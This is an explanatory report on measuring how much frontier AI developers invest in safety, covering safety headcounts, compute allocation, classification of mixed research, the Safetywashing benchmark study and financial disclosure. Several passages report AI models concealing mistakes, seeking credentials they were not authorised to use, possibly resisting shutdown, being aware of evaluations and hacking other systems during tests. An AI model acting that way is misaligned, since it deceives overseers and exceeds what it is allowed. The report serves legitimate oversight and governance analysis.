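# Measuring how much AI developers invest in safety

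## What outsiders want to know and why they cannot see it

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are at or near the most capable level of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best known in the West; Chinese frontier developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek. These companies commonly say that they take safety seriously. Safety work covers the research, testing and safeguards meant to reduce the harm AI systems could do. It includes testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon, training it not to deceive its users, and blocking a customer who is using it to break into computers. Safety work competes for staff, money and machines with capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply.

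Outsiders mostly don't know how the two compare inside any given company. Researchers, journalists and, recently, some of the companies have tried to measure this by counting safety staff, publishing how computing power is divided, grading developers against one another and proposing independent audits.

### Who would act on the answer

If a bank or health ministry could tell which AI developers were careful, it would buy from them, or at least keep careless developers' models away from payments and patient records. Few buyers can find this out for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, argues that shared outside assessments would let buyers without deep technical expertise make this choice. It also warns that the standard of reasonable care in using these systems is unsettled, so a purchase that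 looks sensible today may look negligent after something goes wrong.

Investors also have a financial interest in knowing how much developers spend on safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing spent roughly 80 of 261 pages on risks, including models that might resist shutdown or conceal information. The draft contained no figure for safety spending. Anthropic called the returns on that spending unclear but said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure systems. It is hard to see how investors could reward spending whose size they do not know. They may be worried about the business rather than humanity at large. In *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Trevor Noren of the investment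 research firm Sage Road Research said the more immediate issue is what misbehaving models mean for the company's ability to grow.

Insurers have to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that specialists in AI risk put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens, possibly hundreds, of billions of dollars. Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models but caps it at $50 million. Other insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies, a trend that the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* traces through new standard clauses for liability cover. A blanket exclusion affects the customers of careful and careless developers alike. With better information, insurers could charge the two groups differently, and Brundage and colleagues expect businesses that choose audited models to get better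 terms.

Regulators have to decide which AI developers to inspect and whether voluntary promises are enough. Some of what they learn depends on the developers' goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

An engineer with job offers from two AI developers cannot see which one gives its safety team the staff and computing power it needs, and may find out only after joining. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI the same year, warning that the company was putting engagement ahead of users' welfare when tuning its models. A March 2026 Bloomberg column, carried by Mint, described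 both departures. Two resignations are weak evidence about two large companies, but candidates have little other information.

Developers also want to know what their rivals are doing. A company willing to spend more on safety, or to release its models more slowly, needs to know whether its competitors would do the same. If it cannot see what they do, restraint seems to give them an advantage. For this reason, some of the analysts and experts whom Wang and Soni cite expect that no leading developer will slow down.

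### What a frontier developer spends its resources on

The largest expense at a frontier developer is compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the figure for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. The workforce is small by comparison, at about 5,300 people, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi, which takes the number from the prospectus that Anthropic later filed publicly.

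*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sorts the work that AI developers' chips do into categories an outsider can follow. Some chips train new models, adjusting a model's internal numbers over a vast number of examples until it performs well. Others run experiments, in which researchers try out ideas for better training methods or data, usually on a smaller scale, before anyone commits to a full training run. Chips also run finished models for customers, such as when someone types a question into a chatbot, and for the company's own staff, who use them to write code and increasingly to do research. Testing takes compute too, since evaluators put a model through thousands of tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Safeguard classifiers, which are programs that monitor the traffic for signs of misuse, also use compute. Some chips are idle because they are spares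 or were recently installed.

The financial accounts show this division only in outline. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that $2.38 billion of Anthropic's half-year compute bill went on serving paying customers. It estimates that at most $640 million went on free access and at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, on training, research and internal use. The breakdown does not list safety work separately. Tests and safety experiments are presumably part of the two-thirds, while the classifiers that screen customers' traffic may be counted in the cost of serving them. Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split.

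Safety research shares computing power with a developer's other work, so money alone does not capture what the developer gives up for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simplifies the allocation to a three-way division among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, each extra hour of chip time for safety research has to come from one of the other two. The company either serves its customers less or advances more slowly, and either one puts it at a disadvantage in a race. Many people therefore read the division as a sign of a developer's priorities.

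### The information gap

A developer knows how much effort it puts into safety, but outsiders see only its products and statements. They are like someone buying a used car who cannot look under the bonnet.

Suppose that half the cars of a certain model are sound and worth $10,000, and the other half have hidden faults and are worth $4,000. Sellers know which kind they have, but buyers don't, so buyers offer at most the average, $7,000. At that price, owners of sound cars would rather keep them. Faulty cars then make up a larger share of those on sale, and buyers lower their offers further. The owner of a sound car would gladly tell the buyer that it is sound, but the owner of a faulty one can make the same claim just as easily.

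Brundage and colleagues see the AI market as prone to what economists call adverse selection. A responsible developer pays for its safety work, while a less cautious one can make similar claims and spend less. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the responsible developer's extra spending wins it no extra business.

The comparison is imperfect, and the differences mostly make matters worse. A car buyer can pay a mechanic to inspect the car, but most outside evaluators of AI models get the same access as ordinary users, as Brundage and colleagues found in their survey of current practice. A developer that grants more access can strongly influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and the publication of its findings. Published results seldom make clear the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. A faulty car mainly harms its buyer, whereas an AI system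 that helps someone attack a hospital's computers harms people who never chose a developer.

A developer may also be unsure how safe its own models are. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models may be aware of its evaluations, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. If a developer opened its records, outsiders could learn what it knows about its safety effort, but much of the uncertainty about the results would remain.

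Not all the secrecy is self-serving. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, review internal data and interview staff about the speed of its progress. The published version had heavy redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that naming the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. His argument is fair for research methods but much weaker for headcounts, yet none of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI supplied a number when the Bloomberg columnist asked how many people they had working on safety.

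Anthropic has since moved some way towards disclosure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three measurements to help outsiders see what is going on inside AI companies. One of them is how a developer divides up its compute.

### Inputs, processes and outcomes

An outsider who wants to judge a developer can look at what it puts in, what it does, or what comes of it.

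An input indicator measures the resources a developer devotes to safety, such as staff. After the companies declined to answer, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles on the columnist's behalf. It identified 373 people in full-time safety roles among more than 11,000 employees at the four companies.

A process indicator records whether a developer follows a certain practice, such as publishing safety tests. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine models had results available at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests in private, so the count of published results is weak evidence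 of how much testing they did.

An outcome indicator measures how safe the resulting systems or practices are. The most obvious one is a count of incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, including concealing mistakes and seeking credentials they weren't authorized to use. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* notes that the reporting was voluntary and that the industry has no common standard for it. Without a common standard, a low count could mean either that a company's models are safe or that the company hardly monitors them.

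Everyone ultimately cares about outcomes, but they are hard to use as a measure of safety because a careless developer can go years without a catastrophe. Suppose one developer runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and another runs 5 percent. After three years, the chance of a clean record is about 97 percent for the first and 86 percent for the second. Most likely both records are clean, and until a catastrophe happens, nobody can tell from them which company was careful and which was lucky.

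Inputs are available sooner, and some can be counted. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. But inputs indicate something about safety only if spending more makes systems safer. Gan's model assumes this link by treating safety research as a source of knowledge that lowers later danger. In practice, spending and safety can be only loosely related. One person was the main author of the constitution that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. The Bloomberg columnist offers this as a sign of thin investment, but it equally shows how much one well-placed employee can matter, and that a headcount can reveal little about that influence.

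### The claim and the doubts about it

The case for measuring investment in safety is that customers, investors and recruits could favour the safer companies if they had comparable, independently checked figures for each developer. Regulators would also have something definite to act on.

Parts of the industry accept a version of this argument. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that mandatory disclosure of safety practices would help the public and policymakers tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones, and would provide evidence on whether more regulation is needed. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular audited statements of how companies use their compute. These are mainly meant to let companies prove to one another and to governments that they are slowing down, rather than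 to guide customers, so the figures need not be public.

The claim is open to three doubts: whether the figures mean anything, whether outsiders can trust them, and whether anyone responds to them. When Glass.ai estimated that Anthropic had 119 safety staff, Anthropic replied that the number materially understated its effort because safety was part of the work of all its key teams. If so, a headcount of safety specialists misses much of what it is supposed to measure, but if not, the reply lets a company claim almost any number it likes. Trust is a problem even when a company volunteers a figure. Anthropic has put the safety share of its research compute at about 6 percent, based on its own count for one sample week. Customers may also go on choosing the cheapest or most capable model, whatever the figures show. Anthropic gave this last doubt some support when it told investors that new models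 drive its customers' usage, and with it the company's revenue.

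## Deciding what counts as safety work

The number of staff or chip-hours a developer devotes to safety depends heavily on which work counts as safety. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022 on what they call safe AI development. Of these, 31 were about training models with human feedback, which also makes chatbots more pleasant and useful to talk to. Excluding those papers as product development leaves 49, and also excluding those on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, leaves 30.

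The collection ends in July 2024, so it is out of date as a record of what companies publish, but its list of categories is still usable. Delaney and colleagues drew the list from earlier research agendas and conversations with experts. They also judged how much each kind of research makes AI systems more useful to customers.

| Category | What the researchers do | Benefit to the product |
|---|---|---|
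| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements of their answers, including answers that people find hard to judge | Large: models become much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | Indirect but possibly significant |
| Robustness | Improve behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | Opens up higher-stakes uses, sometimes at a cost in peak performance |
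| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or inclinations | Some lessons carry over to building better systems |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a system's tendency to gather power and resources | Possibly negative |
| Honest AI | Get systems to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | Large: fewer false answers |
| Safety by design | Look for alternatives to today's methods that are safer from the start | Unlikely in the near future |
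| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | Little |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple systems with bad traits, such as deceptiveness, in order to study them | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | Study the risks when AI systems deal with one another | Valuable as such dealings become common |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Prevent harm even from a system inclined to act against its developer's wishes | Little, beyond allowing wider use |

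### Six disputed cases

Interpretability seems to be one of the easier cases. If it worked well, developers could check a model for deception before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers located concepts such as unsafe code and deception inside a medium-sized language model, then changed its behaviour by turning some of them up or down. The case against counting interpretability is that engineers can more easily improve what they understand, so the same knowledge may lead to better products, though nobody knows in advance which improvements it will bring. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic's safety figure includes work such as interpretability, alignment (getting models to act as people intend) and evaluation tests. A remote and uncertain commercial benefit seems a poor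 reason to leave interpretability out, because hardly any research would qualify by that standard.

Training from human feedback is harder to classify. People compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, and it does make chatbots less likely to insult users or explain how to commit crimes. But Delaney and colleagues judge its largest benefit to be helpfulness, and a company selling a chatbot would want it even if it had no interest in safety. Their category also includes debate, a method in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge, which in 2024 was still far from use in any product. The category therefore combines routine work on commercial models with speculative research.

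The compute disclosure that Dean and Larsen propose has a separate category for misuse filters, the classifiers that screen customers' traffic. In their illustrative example, the filters use 4 percent of all compute and safety research without capability benefits uses another 4 percent, so counting the filters as safety work would double the safety share. The argument for counting them is that a filter that stops someone from getting help with a weapon reduces harm today, and little research does that. The argument against is that filtering grows with traffic. A developer whose sales double may need twice as much filtering just to stay as safe as before, which would look like a large increase in safety spending.

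Nearly everyone would count tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help design a biological weapon, as safety work, because developers use the results to decide what they can safely release. But evaluators often have to make a model better at the task, with extra training or software tools, to find out the worst it can do. Delaney and colleagues give the example of METR's tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves and keep running without help. Such methods might also be useful to anyone trying to build more capable agents. Developers also have reason to design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass, and counting the hours spent on testing would give these tests the same weight as good ones.

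Cybersecurity matters to safety because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Developers also have a commercial reason to pay for it, as any software firm does, because it protects their most valuable property. Delaney and colleagues classify research on preventing model theft as part of technical AI governance, a neighbouring field, rather than safe AI development. A measure could count only the protection that goes beyond what the model's commercial value would justify, but an outsider would probably struggle to tell where that begins.

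The last case is content moderation, which keeps hate speech, stereotypes and private information out of what a model produces. These harms affect people now, but a developer could employ many moderators, mostly to avoid embarrassment, while doing nothing about catastrophic risks. Delaney and colleagues leave out tests for such content because they focus on large-scale misuse and accidents. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) includes bias among the areas of AI safety. Neither choice is wrong, because a hospital worried about discrimination and a government worried about weapons need totals that count different work.

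### Mixed work and three ways to count it

Much of the difficulty comes from work that makes a system both safer and more capable. Someone compiling a figure can count all of this work as safety, count all of it as capability research, or split it between the two.

The decision about how much mixed work to count as safety can change which developer ranks higher. Suppose developer A puts 5 percent of its research compute into work that improves only safety and 20 percent into mixed work, while developer B puts in 10 percent and 5 percent, respectively. If all mixed work counts as safety, A's safety share is 25 percent and B's is 15 percent. If half of it counts, A still leads, 15 percent to 12.5. If none of it counts, B leads, 10 percent to 5.

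Counting everything as safety favours developers like A, whose safety research overlaps heavily with their products. It also rewards developers for labelling their work generously. Ren and colleagues complain of "safety by association", in which research by safety teams or well-known safety researchers gets the safety label by default, even when it would be an ordinary capabilities paper with different authors and slightly different framing.

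Splitting mixed work between safety and capability seems fairest, but it favours whoever chooses the proportions. The people who know a project best work for the company, and two honest researchers could disagree about whether its benefits are 30 percent safety or 70. A cruder rule assigns each project to its main purpose, but it still needs a way to settle ties. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

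Dean and Larsen use a stricter rule, under which compute counts as "capabilities" compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They want developers to shift compute away from capability research and to be able to prove it, so the serious mistake is to overlook capability research that a company has labeled as something else. They list such mislabeling among the loopholes that worry them most, and they point out that it can happen without deliberate deception. Staff under pressure to report a low capability figure will find safety benefits in all sorts of projects, but under this rule those benefits don't change how the compute is counted.

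Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capability work precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think this matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute it has assigned to another category. Their general rule for capability research covers work with any positive effect on capabilities, but their category for other research includes work whose benefits to capabilities are "minimal". The looser standard is probably the only workable one, because the strict rule, read literally, would classify much interpretability research, and perhaps many dangerous-capability tests, as capability research.

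This rule favours developers like B, whose safety researchers work on things that no customer would pay for. A developer gets no credit for research that makes its models both less dangerous and more reliable. If outsiders used the resulting figure to judge how responsible a company is, the company could improve its standing by choosing safety research with no practical use. Removing capability research also leaves some work unrelated to safety, which might include a survey of how office workers use chatbots. These faults matter a good deal when choosing a supplier, though they hardly matter when checking whether a company has slowed down.

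Regulators may not need to separate safety research from capabilities research. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project predicts that most research will mix the two. It argues that a regulator could hardly separate them, because the company knows far more about the work and much of it is truly ambiguous. The group suggests counting research as safety work if the company publishes the code and results. A company that used this allowance for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. The group acknowledges that researchers might keep the company's newest code out of their safety experiments for fear of giving it away, and so learn less about the systems that matter most. Alternatively, auditors could confirm that the work concerns safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability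 insights from it, which would in effect let an outsider decide how to split mixed work.

### The *Safetywashing* study

In 2024 Ren and colleagues tried to settle part of this dispute by testing whether safety scores rise as models become more capable. If a score does, a company can raise it just by building a bigger model. The tests used models that are now long out of date, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral.

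First they gave each model a capability score. They took results from 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results on which the models differed most, and used that sum as the score. For the chat models, it captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

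Next they ranked the 26 chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. The Spearman correlation shows how well two such rankings agree. It is 100 percent if the most capable model is also the safest and so on down the list, around zero if the rankings are unrelated, and minus 100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. These are some of their results:

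| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as awarding a scholarship | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
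| Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. They called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". One of their examples is a set of bias questions that its creators had included only as a contrast to their real test. Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety metric, even though scores on it had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

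The choice of formula can produce the same confusion. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time, and another is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the first is right more often. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that isolates calibration error.

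In the study by Ren and colleagues, a high correlation with capability means that a property tends to improve as models grow, so a good score is weak evidence of any special effort. The property can still be valuable, since a model that avoids misconceptions is better than one that doesn't, whatever the reason. The negative correlation for the weapons benchmark follows almost automatically from its design. It consists of questions about dangerous knowledge, so a model that knows more biology will get more of them right and score as less safe. The study also compared finished models, whereas someone counting staff or compute has to classify projects. A project could produce a training method that makes models more truthful at a given level of capability, even though truthfulness also rises with size.

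*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much AI helps people carry out malicious tasks, cites the finding as established, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) complicates it. That paper compares 56 benchmarks to see whether those with the same label rank models in the same way. Benchmarks of a given capability generally did. Benchmarks labelled as testing refusal, safety detection or bias often did not, and many of their correlations with one another were close to zero or negative. If these were all really capability tests, they should have agreed much better. The paper does not conclude that the tests are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several separate parts.

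Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, show similar disagreement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports results from four agent-safety benchmarks run on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The three benchmarks with broad coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. After allowing for the models' general knowledge, the researchers detected no link between any of the three safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. On one benchmark, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would outscore five of the 21 models with valid results. So a better safety score can come from a more capable model, progress on one narrow problem, or a quirk in the marking. Ren and colleagues' advice to report each new benchmark's correlation with capability addresses only the first of these.

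### Work a company would do for profit

Much safety work pays for itself, and some people would say that it is therefore no evidence of a company's commitment. Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial reasons for it: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. They expected companies to keep working on human feedback, interpretability, robustness and evaluations, for which at least one of these reasons is strong. There were few papers on honest AI in 2024, but they expected more work on it because customers want accurate answers.

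They saw little commercial reason for three other categories. Research on model organisms can embarrass a company, because announcing that it has built a deceptive AI may frighten the public and encourage new regulation. If something later goes wrong, a court may also use the research as evidence that the company knew its products could be unsafe. In multi-agent safety, it may be unclear whom to blame when several companies' systems interact badly, so no single company has much reason to prevent it. Safety by design requires years of work on alternatives to the methods that earn money now.

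Companies do not always follow these tendencies. Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Some of that research was probably relevant to safety, though the team did not describe it that way.

Whether profitable safety work should count depends on what the figure is for. A hospital buying an AI system may care only that the work gets done, whatever the developer's motive. A regulator or a prospective employee may want to know what the developer will do when safety costs it money. Profitable safety work is weak evidence of that, because a developer that cared little about safety would do it too.

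Excluding profitable work would also create problems, because outsiders cannot observe motives and what is profitable changes. If a government made dangerous-capability tests compulsory, every developer would have a commercial reason to run them, and a figure that excluded such work would fall just as the whole industry began testing. It seems better to count the work and publish it by category, with human feedback and robustness listed separately from model organisms. Readers interested in spending that sacrifices profit could then ignore the categories that any company would fund for commercial reasons.

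### Safety as part of everyone's job

A more basic objection is that nobody can separate safety from the rest of a developer's work. Anthropic came close to this position when it responded to an outside estimate of its safety staff by saying that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. The objection has some merit. An engineer choosing training data may both remove dangerous material and improve the model's writing. A company whose product engineers can stop a risky release may well be safer than one with a large safety department that nobody listens to, but a count of safety specialists would rank the second company higher. AI Futures Project's expectation that most research will be mixed also supports the objection.

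But if nobody has separated safety work from other work, a company's safety effort can't be compared with another company's, or with its own a year earlier. If safety is part of nearly everyone's job at Anthropic, the true effort lies somewhere between Glass.ai's count of 119 specialists and the whole workforce of about 5,300, which is too wide a range to be useful.

Anthropic has shown that safety work can be roughly separated from other work. When it published the safety share of its research compute in September 2026, it stated its rule for classifying mixed work, so outsiders can object to the rule or recalculate with another. It could do something similar for staff by asking a sample of employees from every team how they had spent a given week and publishing the instructions for sorting their answers. The result would be imprecise, but it would include the time of a product engineer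 who spends a day a week on safeguards, which a count of job titles misses.

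## Estimating staff, money and published research from outside

Outsiders can't ask a developer's engineers how they spend their time, so they have to work from public material, mainly employees' online profiles, financial filings and published research.

### Counting safety staff

The best-known count of safety staff is in Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), a Bloomberg column. For the column, the firm Glass.ai searched the web in March 2026 and found 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which is at most 3.4 percent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

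Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, looking for people who align AI tools with human values, keep the tools secure or stop them from sending users into psychosis. According to Mint's version of the column, Glass.ai also counted some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

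These choices could make the estimate too high. The 373 may include people who reported a flaw for a reward but never worked for the company, or fellows who stayed for only a few months. If the 11,000 employees don't include them, the share is too high. Someone whose profile mentions safety may also spend most of the week on other work.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. Some engineers have no public profile, and others have job titles that don't indicate what they work on. Olson accepted that the search had probably missed relevant staff at each company.

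OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind described an extensive team working across the company. xAI did not reply. Anthropic was the most specific, referring to people whose "day job" is reducing risks from advanced AI. If Anthropic knows the estimate is too low by that standard, it could presumably count those people.

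The companies may well be right that the count is too low, but the error would have to be very large to change the overall conclusion. If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true number is 746, or less than 7 percent of the workforce. If it missed four out of five, the share is still only about 17 percent. The estimate is therefore good evidence that safety specialists are a small minority of the four companies' combined workforce. It is not good enough to rank the companies, because employees at one may write fuller profiles than those at another, which could easily produce a difference of a few dozen people.

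Dividing the 119 by the workforce of about 5,300 that thezvi found in Anthropic's prospectus would also be a mistake. The workforce figure is for the end of September 2026, six months after the column appeared, and the company may have been much smaller in March.

A narrower definition gives much lower numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts technical safety staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. It lists 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, out of about 600 at all the organisations it covers. Glass.ai counted 254 at those two companies and xAI. Probably few of them were at xAI, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Hiring in the months between the two counts may explain some of the gap, but the different definitions probably explain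 most of it.

Job advertisements show where a company plans to add staff. The research group Epoch AI analysed open roles at the same four companies that Glass.ai studied. Over a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. This does not mean that either company hired fewer safety researchers, because the total number of openings may also have grown. The same method could be used to track safety roles at one company from year to year. Some advertisements lead to no hire and others to several, but this would matter less for a trend if the proportions stayed about the same each year.

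### What companies reveal about their own teams

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveyed the companies directly for its summer 2026 index. It asked each company to list the teams that worked mainly on technical safety research, with the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers. Companies were asked to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as filters against misuse, from longer-term research, such as interpretability. Complete answers would have solved several problems with Glass.ai's estimate.

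Five of the nine companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a staff count, reporting "10+" technical staff in a Safety Center that works on product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including one on dangerous-capability tests, and named the two people in charge, but did not say how many people worked for them. Anthropic named its teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and red-teaming (attacking its own models to find weaknesses), and said it had others. Meta named two teams. The published table has no answer from Google DeepMind to this question.

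A list of teams shows which problems a company has assigned to someone, but not how many people work on them. Z.ai's answer of "10+" is less informative than it looks, because it has no upper limit and leaves out any longer-term research. Z.ai is now the only one of the five companies that critics can accuse of having a small team using its own figure, so the others have little incentive to answer next time.

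Companies disclose more when they move people into safety work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that on 31 August 2026, after its models had hacked other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic announced that it was lending 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them, but he did not say how large that fraction was.

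In late November, Amodei (2026) announced voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a further transfer of staff. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Most came from the teams that train its models or run them for users. Anthropic was now moving more than 100 additional people, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes them as technical employees too. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January.

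These transfers are better evidence of commitment than a general statement that safety is part of everyone's job, because they take engineers off the training teams who would otherwise be building the next model. But nobody can tell how large the change is without knowing how many people worked on safety before. Another 100 people would nearly double the safety staff if Glass.ai's estimate of 119 was still about right in November, but would add only a tenth if the true number was 1,000.

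Some of the transferred staff may also be doing work that Anthropic would have needed anyway. Anthropic reported in its November essay that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Like most security work, this serves the company's commercial interests as well as safety. It is also unclear from the announcements how long people will stay in their new jobs. A company has good reason to publicise a transfer to safety work, but little reason to mention it if the engineers later go back.

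### Safety in company accounts

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing include detailed finances but no figure for safety spending. The draft prospectus put operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, the Los Angeles Times reported. Of this, $7.33 billion went to computing power for training and running models, about three times as much as in 2024. The remaining $5.32 billion covered everything else, from salaries to marketing.

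The version that Anthropic later filed publicly groups costs by business function. Tom's Hardware describes three main groups: running models for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Research and development cost about five times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Most safety research presumably belongs in that group, but the accounts don't show whether safety spending grew, or by how much.

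Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic told investors safety work was "resource-intensive" and that the company had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety. These categories overlap because safety researchers are expensive talent and use computing power, so any figure for safety spending would depend on how Anthropic assigned shared costs.

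US accounting rules do not require companies to report how much they spend on safety. A company must report its total research and development expense for the year, but it need not say what the research was for. A drug company, for example, can report one total for both the search for new medicines and the trials that test whether they are safe. Companies with several lines of business must also report results for each one, but a safety department would not qualify because a line of business normally has to be capable of earning revenue.

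A new US rule requires listed companies to split their main expense lines by type, such as employee pay and depreciation, for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. Anthropic's accounts for 2027 should therefore show how much of its research budget goes on pay, but they won't show how much of that pay goes to safety researchers. An accountant can check wages against a payroll, but deciding whether a researcher's project counts as safety work takes technical judgement, and experts disagree about it.

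Securities law also requires companies to disclose information that would matter to a reasonable investor. Safety spending arguably qualifies at a company that warns at such length about its own models, but Anthropic seems to have judged that describing the risks was enough. Wang and Soni compare Anthropic's roughly 80 pages of risk factors with about 38 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Page counts are a poor substitute for a budget, because companies describe risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits and extra pages require very little spending.

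Other developers' accounts are even less helpful. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but has since postponed the listing, so the public has no comparable document. Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes Google DeepMind's costs in its own accounts, and SpaceX does the same with xAI's. Outsiders cannot see these developers' total research spending, let alone how much of it goes to safety.

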